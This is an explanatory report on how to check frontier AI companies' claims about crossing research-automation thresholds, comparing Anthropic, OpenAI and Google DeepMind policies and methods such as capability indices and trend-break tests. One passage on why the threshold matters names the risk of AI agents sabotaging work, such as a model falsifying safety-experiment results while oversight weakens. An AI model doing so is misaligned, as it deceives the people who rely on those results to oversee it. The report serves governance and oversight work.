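# Checking AI companies' claims about research automation against their safety thresholds

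## AI research automation and the thresholds companies set for it

AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work that human AI researchers and engineers used to do. Several of the companies that build the most capable models have published safety policies that call for extra precautions or disclosure once this automation, or the speed-up it brings, reaches a stated level, called a threshold. Each company decides for itself whether it has reached its threshold, mostly using data that nobody outside the company can see. Outsiders who read its conclusion must work out what it means, what evidence would support it, and who could examine that evidence.

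### The work, and how much of it AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model, one near the limit of what current AI can do, into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computing infrastructure and monitor training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. In practice, the two overlap. For example, someone might suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics, write the code to test the idea on a small model, run it, work out whether the gain is real, and then argue for or against using far more computing power on it.

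AI has taken over these steps unevenly, with the most progress in coding. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Claude also runs experiments well once a person has set the goal. In Anthropic's view, people are still better at choosing problems and judging which results to trust, though the gap is narrowing. Anthropic had its models propose the next step at 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had gone down a wrong path. The best model, in April 2026, proposed a better step than the researcher 64% of the time, as judged by another instance of Claude. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were judged better only about 20% of the time.

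Two more recent results are from November 2026. In the pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models chosen at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The ratio doesn't include any speed-up from Opus 4.6 over unaided work, and it comes from one task with a clear score. The second result comes from ordinary, less tidy work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's publications, six models, including two of the strongest available, all fell short of the group's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own work.

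### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy stating which AI capabilities call for which precautions. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. Sixteen companies promised to write such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework).

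In most of these policies, the company names a capability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the company promises to have certain safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" level, and even during development for one that reaches "Critical". Six of the twelve frameworks covered the automation of AI research in some form, namely those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Magic.

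Companies' frameworks began as voluntary policies, and lawmakers have since built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, describe in it how they set and assess thresholds, and comply with it. However, this legal duty may not cover every threshold a company announces. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) voluntary and addresses legal requirements that differ from it in separate documents.

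### Why research automation has its own threshold

Research automation matters because it could bring every other dangerous capability sooner. This risk is less direct than that of a model that can help someone make a weapon. Anthropic says it singles out AI research because speeding it up could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking, sets out the argument more fully. Part of the argument is that oversight weakens as competition pushes companies to hand most software work to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Staff then follow less of what goes on and find it harder to spot accidents, misuse and sabotage, such as a model falsifying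 the results of a safety experiment.

Automated AI research could also improve capabilities faster than companies can test new safeguards and governments can respond. Theft becomes more serious when a model can do AI research, because the thief can use it to build better models. Governments may not see any of this coming. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the American and British government institutes assessed models only before public release and had no way to track the ones companies were using internally.

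None of this is certain. The same paper describes its accounts of rapid self-improvement as speculative, and allows that AI may never reach the more extreme of the two thresholds it proposes. There is also some evidence that steps which have not sped up can hold back the whole process. As Anthropic's engineers produced more code with Claude, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. A threshold lets a company act under this uncertainty by putting off the most expensive precautions until there are signs that it needs them, which works only if somebody reads those signs correctly.

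Companies differ in what they must do past the threshold. Anthropic plans to run ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, and systematically test how its models behave. It would report on all this in its periodic risk reports, which state its models' risks and whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. Outside review also becomes compulsory. If the public version of a risk report omits information that readers would need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must receive a nearly complete copy and publish an opinion on it.

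These duties used to be stricter. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

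### Not crossed, crossed, soon to be crossed

A threshold claim is a company's statement that it has not crossed a threshold, has crossed it, or soon will. Anthropic made all three kinds of claim in 2026. In February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but admitted in the same notice that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the current threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes this line from Anthropic's S-1, the filing a US company makes before it sells shares to the public. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold.

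These statements call for different evidence. If a company says it has not crossed a threshold, the absence of a measured speed-up supports this claim only if the measurement would have detected one. A company that says it has crossed a threshold has to show that the change is large enough and, where the threshold concerns the pace of progress, that AI plausibly caused it. A company that says it will cross one "soon" is making a forecast, which no later event can prove wrong unless the company states a date and a test. "Crossed" and "soon" can also overlap, because Anthropic's threshold counts a speed-up that the company expects as well as one that it has observed.

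### Reasons to overstate and to understate

A company that sells AI and shares in itself benefits when people believe its models already do the work of researchers. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated their output at about four times what it would have been without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

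Others doubt these claims more strongly. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, says that the poll would be reason to radically shorten forecasts of advanced AI if it were right, but that it probably isn't. In an earlier post, Redwood guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

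The poll measured uplift, how much more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on the acceleration factor, the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated baseline period. Doubling every researcher's output would not necessarily double progress, since progress also depends on computing power and on steps that AI has not sped up. A company can therefore report a fourfold uplift and deny a twofold acceleration without contradicting itself.

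The framework also tempts companies to understate how much AI speeds up their research, because declaring a threshold crossed brings costly work and outside scrutiny and may invite regulation. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. This does not prove bad faith, and Anthropic considered its own estimate more likely too high than too low.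 But readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to a factor of 2.

A company's motives can also be mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and a high acceleration figure also supports that case. Outsiders cannot tell which answer a given company would prefer, so they have to test a claim that it has not reached a threshold as rigorously as a claim that it has.

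### Why this is harder to check than a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so if a company reports that its model solves 90% of them, anyone with the tasks and access to the model can rerun the test. No such test exists for a threshold claim. The fullest outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is convenient for Anthropic, but it has some merit, because a record that shows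 why research sped up may well help a rival do the same.

Full disclosure would not settle the dispute either, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. The assessment's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, but Lorica notes that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analysed the benchmarks. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

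Anthropic accepts that the public cannot see inside AI companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company began to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The reported figures are useful, but outsiders have to take them on trust until those evaluators are at work.

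### The order of the work

An assessor checking a threshold claim starts with its wording. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before, but METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks. Once the wording is precise, the assessor can measure the acceleration factor using a capability index (one score per model, built statistically from its results on many benchmarks) or effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency). The assessor then judges how much of the speed-up AI caused and how much came from staff, compute or other factors. Tests of whether models can do research on their own provide a different kind of evidence, since they do not depend on the company's overall pace.

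A result is more convincing when nobody could have adjusted the test to fit it. Preregistration guards against this by having the company make a dated record of the test, its analysis and its decision rule before anyone knows the outcome. The company also has to keep the artifacts, which are the data, code, logs and model outputs behind a result. It should also record each model's internal deployment date, the day the model became available to most of the staff, because a model may speed up research long before the public hears of it. Others can then attempt a reproduction, which gets the same result from the original material, or a replication, which gets it from newly made material. Much of the original material will stay secret, so this work is often done by an outside assessor, a person or body independent of the company who is given confidential access. Anthropic's threshold in 2026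 is the best-documented case on which to try these steps, and what went wrong there is directly relevant to which disclosure rules companies could follow and outsiders could enforce.

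## Turning a threshold into a claim that can be checked

Suppose a company announces that AI has doubled the pace of its research. The company might mean twice the pace of last year, twice the pace of the years before AI helped much, or twice the pace its staff would manage today without AI. Its records could support one of these claims and contradict another. So before looking at data, an assessor has to establish what quantity the company is measuring, which period is the baseline, what case the present is compared with, what must have caused the change for the claim to be true, and whether a forecast is enough.

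### What three companies count as crossing

Anthropic's threshold, in version 3.4 of its policy, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. One of the two ways to meet the threshold is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.

The other is what the company calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, rather than more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. And it must seem likely that the trend, if it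 continues, will bring even greater acceleration.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also has two levels. The first covers AI whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The second covers AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Either company may have revised its framework since, so an assessor would have to confirm the wording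 in force on the date of a claim.

| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline period | Comparison case | Required cause | Does expectation count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full replacement | Ability of its models to do the work of all research scientists and engineers | None | Human staff, at a cost within a factor of five | None stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, which must double | Fastest stretch without significant AI help, at least three model generations long | That stretch, and also the rate expected now without AI help | Plausibly, in large part, automation of research or engineering | Yes |
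| OpenAI, High | Help that the model gives each researcher | 2024 | The same researchers in 2024 | The model | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Ability of a superhuman research scientist, or time per generation of models, which must fall to a fifth | 2024, for the time test | Equivalent progress in 2024 | The model | Not for the time test, which needs several months of results |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress, which must rise substantially | No years given | Historical rates | Use of AI in development | No |
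| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to do the work of any team that improves AI | None | A human team, at comparable cost | None stated | Not stated |

The thresholds are hard to compare even where they sound alike. OpenAI's time test requires a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's a twofold one, while OpenAI's "High" level concerns uplift rather than the pace of progress. Google DeepMind gives neither a number nor a baseline period, so two assessors with the same data could disagree about what is "substantial". Its automation level is also ambiguous, since "any team" could mean at least one team or every team. Other companies' policies are less specific about pace. Amazon's February 2025 policy, for example, has a threshold for fully automated AI research but none for a measured speed-up.

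Companies also announce milestones that are not thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated a 43% chance that this satisfied a milestone that called for an "autonomous" system, largely because the announcement was so ambiguous. Its forecasters were more confident that Google DeepMind was well short of its alert thresholds for machine-learning research as of October.

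### How Anthropic's wording has moved

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into two levels, which GovAI quotes. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could do everything a junior researcher working remotely does for the company. It reached the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". For a model at the lower level, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", a document explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

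In February 2026 Anthropic replaced both levels with one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at the point where "a model could compress two years" of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, which was how Anthropic had already interpreted the higher level. It dropped the lower level, along with the duty to write an affirmative case, two weeks after saying that level was becoming difficult to rule out. Anthropic justified the rewrite as a whole by arguing that burdensome duties gave it a reason not to declare thresholds crossed. But the new policy also no longer required a verdict on whether its models could replace an entry-level researcher.

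The new wording could lead readers to confuse speeding up research with taking it over. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Evidence that a model can't replace researchers doesn't show whether it could double the pace of their company's research.

Readers pointed out another ambiguity. "Two years in one" could mean doubling overall progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic announced that it meant the former and described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) refers to "some substantive changes". That seems more accurate, because Anthropic replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with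 the rate of progress it would expect without significant AI contributions, added the phrase "observe or expect" and the causation test, and made full replacement of its researchers a separate way to meet the threshold.

Version 3.4, released in July, covers the case where progress is steady or even slowing, but still far faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because whatever is slowing progress might keep cancelling out AI's contribution. It therefore added the second comparison, with the fastest past rate. The trend must also now seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas before it was enough that it "could lead" to it. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI and the process keeps speeding up, but that this "has proven difficult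 to operationalize".

Both July changes make the threshold harder to meet. They may well be justified, but they also make the company's claims harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the updated threshold, but its verdict can't be compared directly with February's because the test has changed. Anthropic also knows its own data when it rewrites the test, so an outsider can't easily tell whether it is correcting bad wording or raising the threshold because its models are about to meet it. The distinction matters most when models are close to the threshold, and METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July, a week after the change, had already crossed the threshold.

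Nothing in the record shows that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid a verdict. The company publishes old versions, marked-up comparisons and its reasons for the changes, which lets outsiders trace them. But under the procedure in version 3.1, it may publish a new text on the day the text takes effect. It would be sensible for Anthropic to report the verdict under both the old and new wording, at least in the first risk report after a change.

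The baseline has become harder to check too. Outsiders can estimate how fast AI progressed from 2018 to 2024, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be progressing today without AI. The second comparison in version 3.4 partly fixes this by using a rate the company has observed. But Anthropic must still decide which years were free of significant AI help. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the August risk report expressed fair confidence that the company's speed-up in 2025 came from factors other than AI. If that is correct, the faster pace of 2025 can become part of the baseline, and later models have to double it. If AI contributed significantly in 2025, the baseline has to come from earlier, slower years, and the threshold is easier to reach.

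### What doubling means in numbers

Versions 3.1 and 3.4 contain the same worked example. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with 3 times as much compute as the year before and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient. Its effective compute then increases by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 in two. Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years of baseline progress in one, so to reach that rate the company would need to increase its effective compute about 81-fold in a single year.

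It is tempting to double 9x and get 18x, but growth of this kind multiplies, so the comparison has to use logarithms:

acceleration factor = log(current yearly growth) ÷ log(baseline yearly growth)

The factor is log 81 ÷ log 9 = 2 for 81x, but only about 1.3 for 18x. Effective compute doubles about every 3.8 months at the old pace, and would have to double about every 1.9 months for a factor of 2.

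Suppose that compute still grows 3x a year, perhaps because the company can't get chips any faster. Algorithms then have to supply the remaining 81 ÷ 3 = 27x, which is three years of the old algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3). The algorithmic pace has to triple for the overall pace to double, because half of the original growth came from compute and that half has not sped up. If the algorithmic pace only doubled, to 9x a year, effective compute would grow 27x and the acceleration factor would be 1.5. A company could therefore truthfully say that AI had doubled its rate of algorithmic progress and still be well short of the threshold.

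The opposite can also happen. If compute grows 27x and algorithms still improve 3x, the total is again 81x, even though AI may have contributed nothing. The threshold therefore needs a condition about what caused the progress. The example also simplifies the threshold, which refers to overall capabilities rather than effective compute, and the two can change at different rates.

### One set of facts, four verdicts

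A hypothetical company's effective compute grew 9x a year from 2018 to 2024, without much help from AI, and still grows 9x a year now. Good ideas have become harder to find, and the company estimates that without AI its growth would have fallen to 3x a year. AI lets each researcher get twice as much done, but no model could replace the staff. Whether this company has crossed Anthropic's threshold depends on which version of the threshold one uses and how one reads it.

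| Wording | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.0, read as researcher productivity | Output per researcher has doubled | Crossed |
| Version 3.0, read as overall progress | 9x now against 9x in 2018–2024, a factor of 1 | Not crossed |
| Version 3.1 | 9x now against 3x without AI, a factor of 2 | Arguably crossed |
| Version 3.4 | 9x now against a fastest past rate of 9x, a factor of 1 | Not crossed |

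The third verdict is only arguable because version 3.1 also required that the trend could lead to greater acceleration, and people might disagree about whether a flat trend could. Anthropic resolved this case in July.

The best wording depends on which danger is the concern. If it is that capabilities will advance faster than safeguards, the overall pace of progress matters, and this company is no more dangerous than before. But a steady pace doesn't rule out the danger that people have handed over so much of the work that they no longer follow it. A comparison with a world without AI would detect that dependence, but under version 3.4 this comparison alone no longer determines whether the threshold has been reached.

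A verdict can also differ between a company and its models. Anthropic declared the threshold met in its filing of 10 November, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The document published with its model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, stated that this model was not considered to have met it. Zinner points out that both can be true. A rate of progress is a property of a series of models and the organisation that builds them, whereas assessors can look for the ability to replace research staff in a single model. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so its forecast has no date or test by which it could be checked.

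Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy required outside review only for risk reports that covered a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic had concluded crosses the research threshold. Version 3.4 still links being "highly capable" to crossing that threshold. If the company crosses the threshold because of its expected pace, but no existing model crosses it alone, it's unclear which model, if any, triggers the review requirement.

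### A template for a threshold claim

A checkable claim has to state the quantity, the baseline, the data cut-off, the models covered, the decision rule and the uncertainty. The cut-off is easy to overlook. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra as concluding in November, from METR's October assessment and Anthropic's policy, that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not, but they were judging the position as of 15 July. Both could be right, because models are improving quickly enough that Anthropic could have crossed the threshold after that date.

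The decision rule matters just as much when the estimate is uncertain. METR's estimate of about 2 for Anthropic had an overall range of roughly 1.3 to 3, against a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. The threshold is just about met if the central estimate must reach 2, but clearly not met if the whole range must lie above 2. A cautious company might act as soon as the top of the range reaches 2, and would have acted well before this point. Anthropic's policy contains no decision rule. The threshold is met if the company "determines" that it is, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide this.

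Here is the template filled in for an invented company that has adopted the acceleration test of version 3.4.

| Part | What the company states |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Yearly growth in the effective compute of its most capable model |
| Baseline | 9x a year, its fastest rate over three model generations without significant AI help (January 2022 to December 2024). It estimates that growth today would be 7x without AI |
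| Data cut-off | 30 September 2026, dating each model by its internal deployment date |
| Models covered | Every model available to most staff by the cut-off, released or not |
| Decision rule | Crossed if the central estimate of the acceleration factor is at least 2 against both rates, AI plausibly caused much of the speed-up, and the trend seems likely to bring more. Forecasts go in a separate claim with their own date |
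| Uncertainty | Growth of 60x a year, with a range of 30x to 120x. The factor is 1.9 (1.5 to 2.2) against the past rate and 2.1 (1.7 to 2.5) against the estimate without AI |

The verdict is "not crossed", because only one of the two factors reaches 2. A reader can now dispute specific points, for example by arguing that AI was already helping in 2024, so the baseline is too high, or that the company should take precautions anyway because the range reaches 2.2. Someone with access to the records could recalculate the 60x figure.

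Cotra (2026) doubts that checking claims is the right place to start. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a post written in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that what AI companies currently say about the risk that people lose control of AI systems is "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra thinks far more concrete evidence is needed first, some of it from outside investigators who form hypotheses and look for creative ways to test them, as scientists do.

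The template resolves only the part of this objection that concerns wording. The invented company's claim is precise enough to be proved wrong, unlike Anthropic's November statement. The figure of 7x without AI looks as exact as the others, but there is no agreed method for producing it, and entering it in the template does not make it reliable. Even a perfect claim about the pace of research would not show whether the models doing that research are trustworthy.

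Even so, neither evidence nor precise claims have to come first. A company that tries to fill in the template will soon find out which numbers it doesn't have, and those are good subjects for the investigations Cotra wants. Anthropic's revisions suggest that evidence can also make the claims more precise, since its staff and readers found the gaps in each definition only when they tried to apply it to particular cases. An early template is likely to need rewriting, so the company should date each version and keep the old ones in use long enough for outsiders to compare the results.

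## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

Detecting whether AI progress has sped up requires a measure that works over several years, and no single benchmark stays useful that long. According to Epoch AI, models tend to saturate a benchmark within one to three years, meaning their scores get too close to the maximum to show further improvement. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index, plot it over time and check whether the trend gets steeper. The answer depends heavily on a few choices that readers rarely see.

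### How a capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count. It relies on item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had taken different exams. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes how to adapt the theory to AI. An AI system takes the place of the student, and a task takes the place of the exam question. Each task has a difficulty and a "discrimination", which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. One common version of the formula is

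chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a model two units above it 88%.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to whole benchmarks, so that it predicts a model's score instead of its chance of answering one question correctly. The team estimated the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, by finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings.

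Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model X was tested only on an easy benchmark and scored 73%, while model Z was tested only on a hard one and scored 50%. Model Y was tested on both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If a is 1 for both benchmarks, Y is two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are three units apart. X is one unit above the easy benchmark and Z is level with the hard one, so Z is two units more able than X, despite its lower score.

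The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch's version sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. This choice only stretches or shifts the whole scale, which doesn't affect a comparison of two growth rates. It is a bigger problem if a point at the top of the scale stands for a different amount of progress than a point at the bottom. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase as the step from 85 to 100.

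Ho and colleagues partly answer this objection. They found that index scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If the same holds for effective compute, then when the slope of the index doubles, the pace of progress, as defined by the acceleration factor, doubles too. But this pattern comes from past data and may not hold for much stronger models.

### The trend-break test

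To run the test, an assessor first decides which models to include, usually those that set a record when they came out. The assessor plots their scores against their release dates and picks a date when the trend may have changed. The assessor then fits one straight line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace of progress hasn't changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled.

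Here are some invented data for one company.

| Model | Public release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 100 |
| B | July 2024 | 105 |
| C | January 2025 | 110 |
| D | July 2025 | 116 |
| E | January 2026 | 127 |

With the break at model C, the line through A, B and C rises 10 points a year. The best-fitting line through C, D and E rises 17 points a year, so the ratio is 1.7. Small changes can put the ratio above or below 2.

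| Change to the invented example | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (break at C) | 10.0 | 17.0 | 1.7 |
| Add model F, July 2026, score 128 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 1.3 |
| Date E by its internal deployment in October 2025 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 2.1 |
| Move the break to B | 10.0 | 14.4 | 1.4 |
| Move the break to D | 10.6 | 22.0 | 2.1 |

None of these calculations contains a mistake, but a company could report a doubling by moving the break to D, or avoid reporting one by waiting for model F. Changing the date has such a large effect because it applies to only one model. If every model were released the same length of time after its internal deployment, using internal dates would shift all the points equally and leave the slopes unchanged. The delay affects the slopes when it varies between models, for example because a company holds back one strong model for extra safety tests.

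Letting a computer choose the break removes the temptation to pick a convenient one, but the test still raises many false alarms. In simulations where the rate of progress doubled across all models, with moderate noise, the test detected the change within two or three months. When nothing had changed, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Ho and colleagues, who ran the simulations, therefore recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. On real data, it put the break in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The ratio was 1.95, just below their detection threshold of 2.

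### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI points out that progress might also speed up gradually, in which case there is no single break to find. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared several trend shapes on four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

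Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure:

- a single straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all others
- a line with at most one break, chosen automatically
- a line whose slope increases slowly, with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a finite date.

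A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured the error on later models, then added one more observation and repeated. The main score was the average error over the following six months, a period Epoch had picked beforehand. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, one of which keeps a company from appearing to improve faster just because it releases models more often. Finally, it checked whether leaving out individual observations changed the ranking of the curves.

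Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best across these three. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but its data included only about a year of models before reasoning models appeared, so a change would have been hard to detect.

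This is good evidence of a speed-up on these measures, but poor evidence of its exact size. Several other accelerating curves fit each measure nearly as well, and they give very different forecasts. The speed-up also dates mostly from 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and the evidence doesn't show that the pace of progress has doubled again since then.

### One model, three ratios

In April 2026, Anthropic used a trend-break test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the model's tests and risks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic built its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then placed the break at three different earlier models.

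| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all three, since any one of them alone would have misled readers. Placing the break at Opus 4.6 more than doubles the later slope but hardly changes the earlier one. The later line then covers only the two months between the release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February and the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April. If it only joins these two models, announcing Mythos Preview a month later would have cut the ratio from 4.28 to about 2.9.

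The result also depends on whether one measures a single company's progress or the whole field's. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outsiders who converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale found Mythos Preview roughly on the existing trend. Anthropic may have been behind on the public index and caught up. In that case, the company could have sped up compared with its own past while the field as a whole did not.

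Todd also mentions that Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. This error affects comparisons with other companies' models, but it wouldn't change Anthropic's own slope ratios if it only shifted or stretched the scale.

### Time horizons

METR measures progress in a unit that is easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. METR found signs that the doubling time of this horizon fell from about seven months to about four in 2024. That makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the 1.95 that Ho and colleagues got from their index.

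The two measures agree, which is reassuring, but they are less independent than they look because they rate many of the same models on similar kinds of work. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the 2024 acceleration could be a measurement artefact common to both.

Time horizons are also getting harder to measure, because the tasks are becoming too short for the newest models. Todd puts Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours with a 50% success rate, and expected about 40 hours for Mythos Preview based on its index score. The longest task in METR's set at the time was 30 hours. To measure such a model properly, METR would need tasks that take people a week or more, and would need to find out how long people take on them. Using an 80% success rate eases the problem somewhat, because it shortens the horizon. Todd expected only about six hours for Mythos Preview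 at that rate, well within the range of the existing tasks.

### How the ratio misleads

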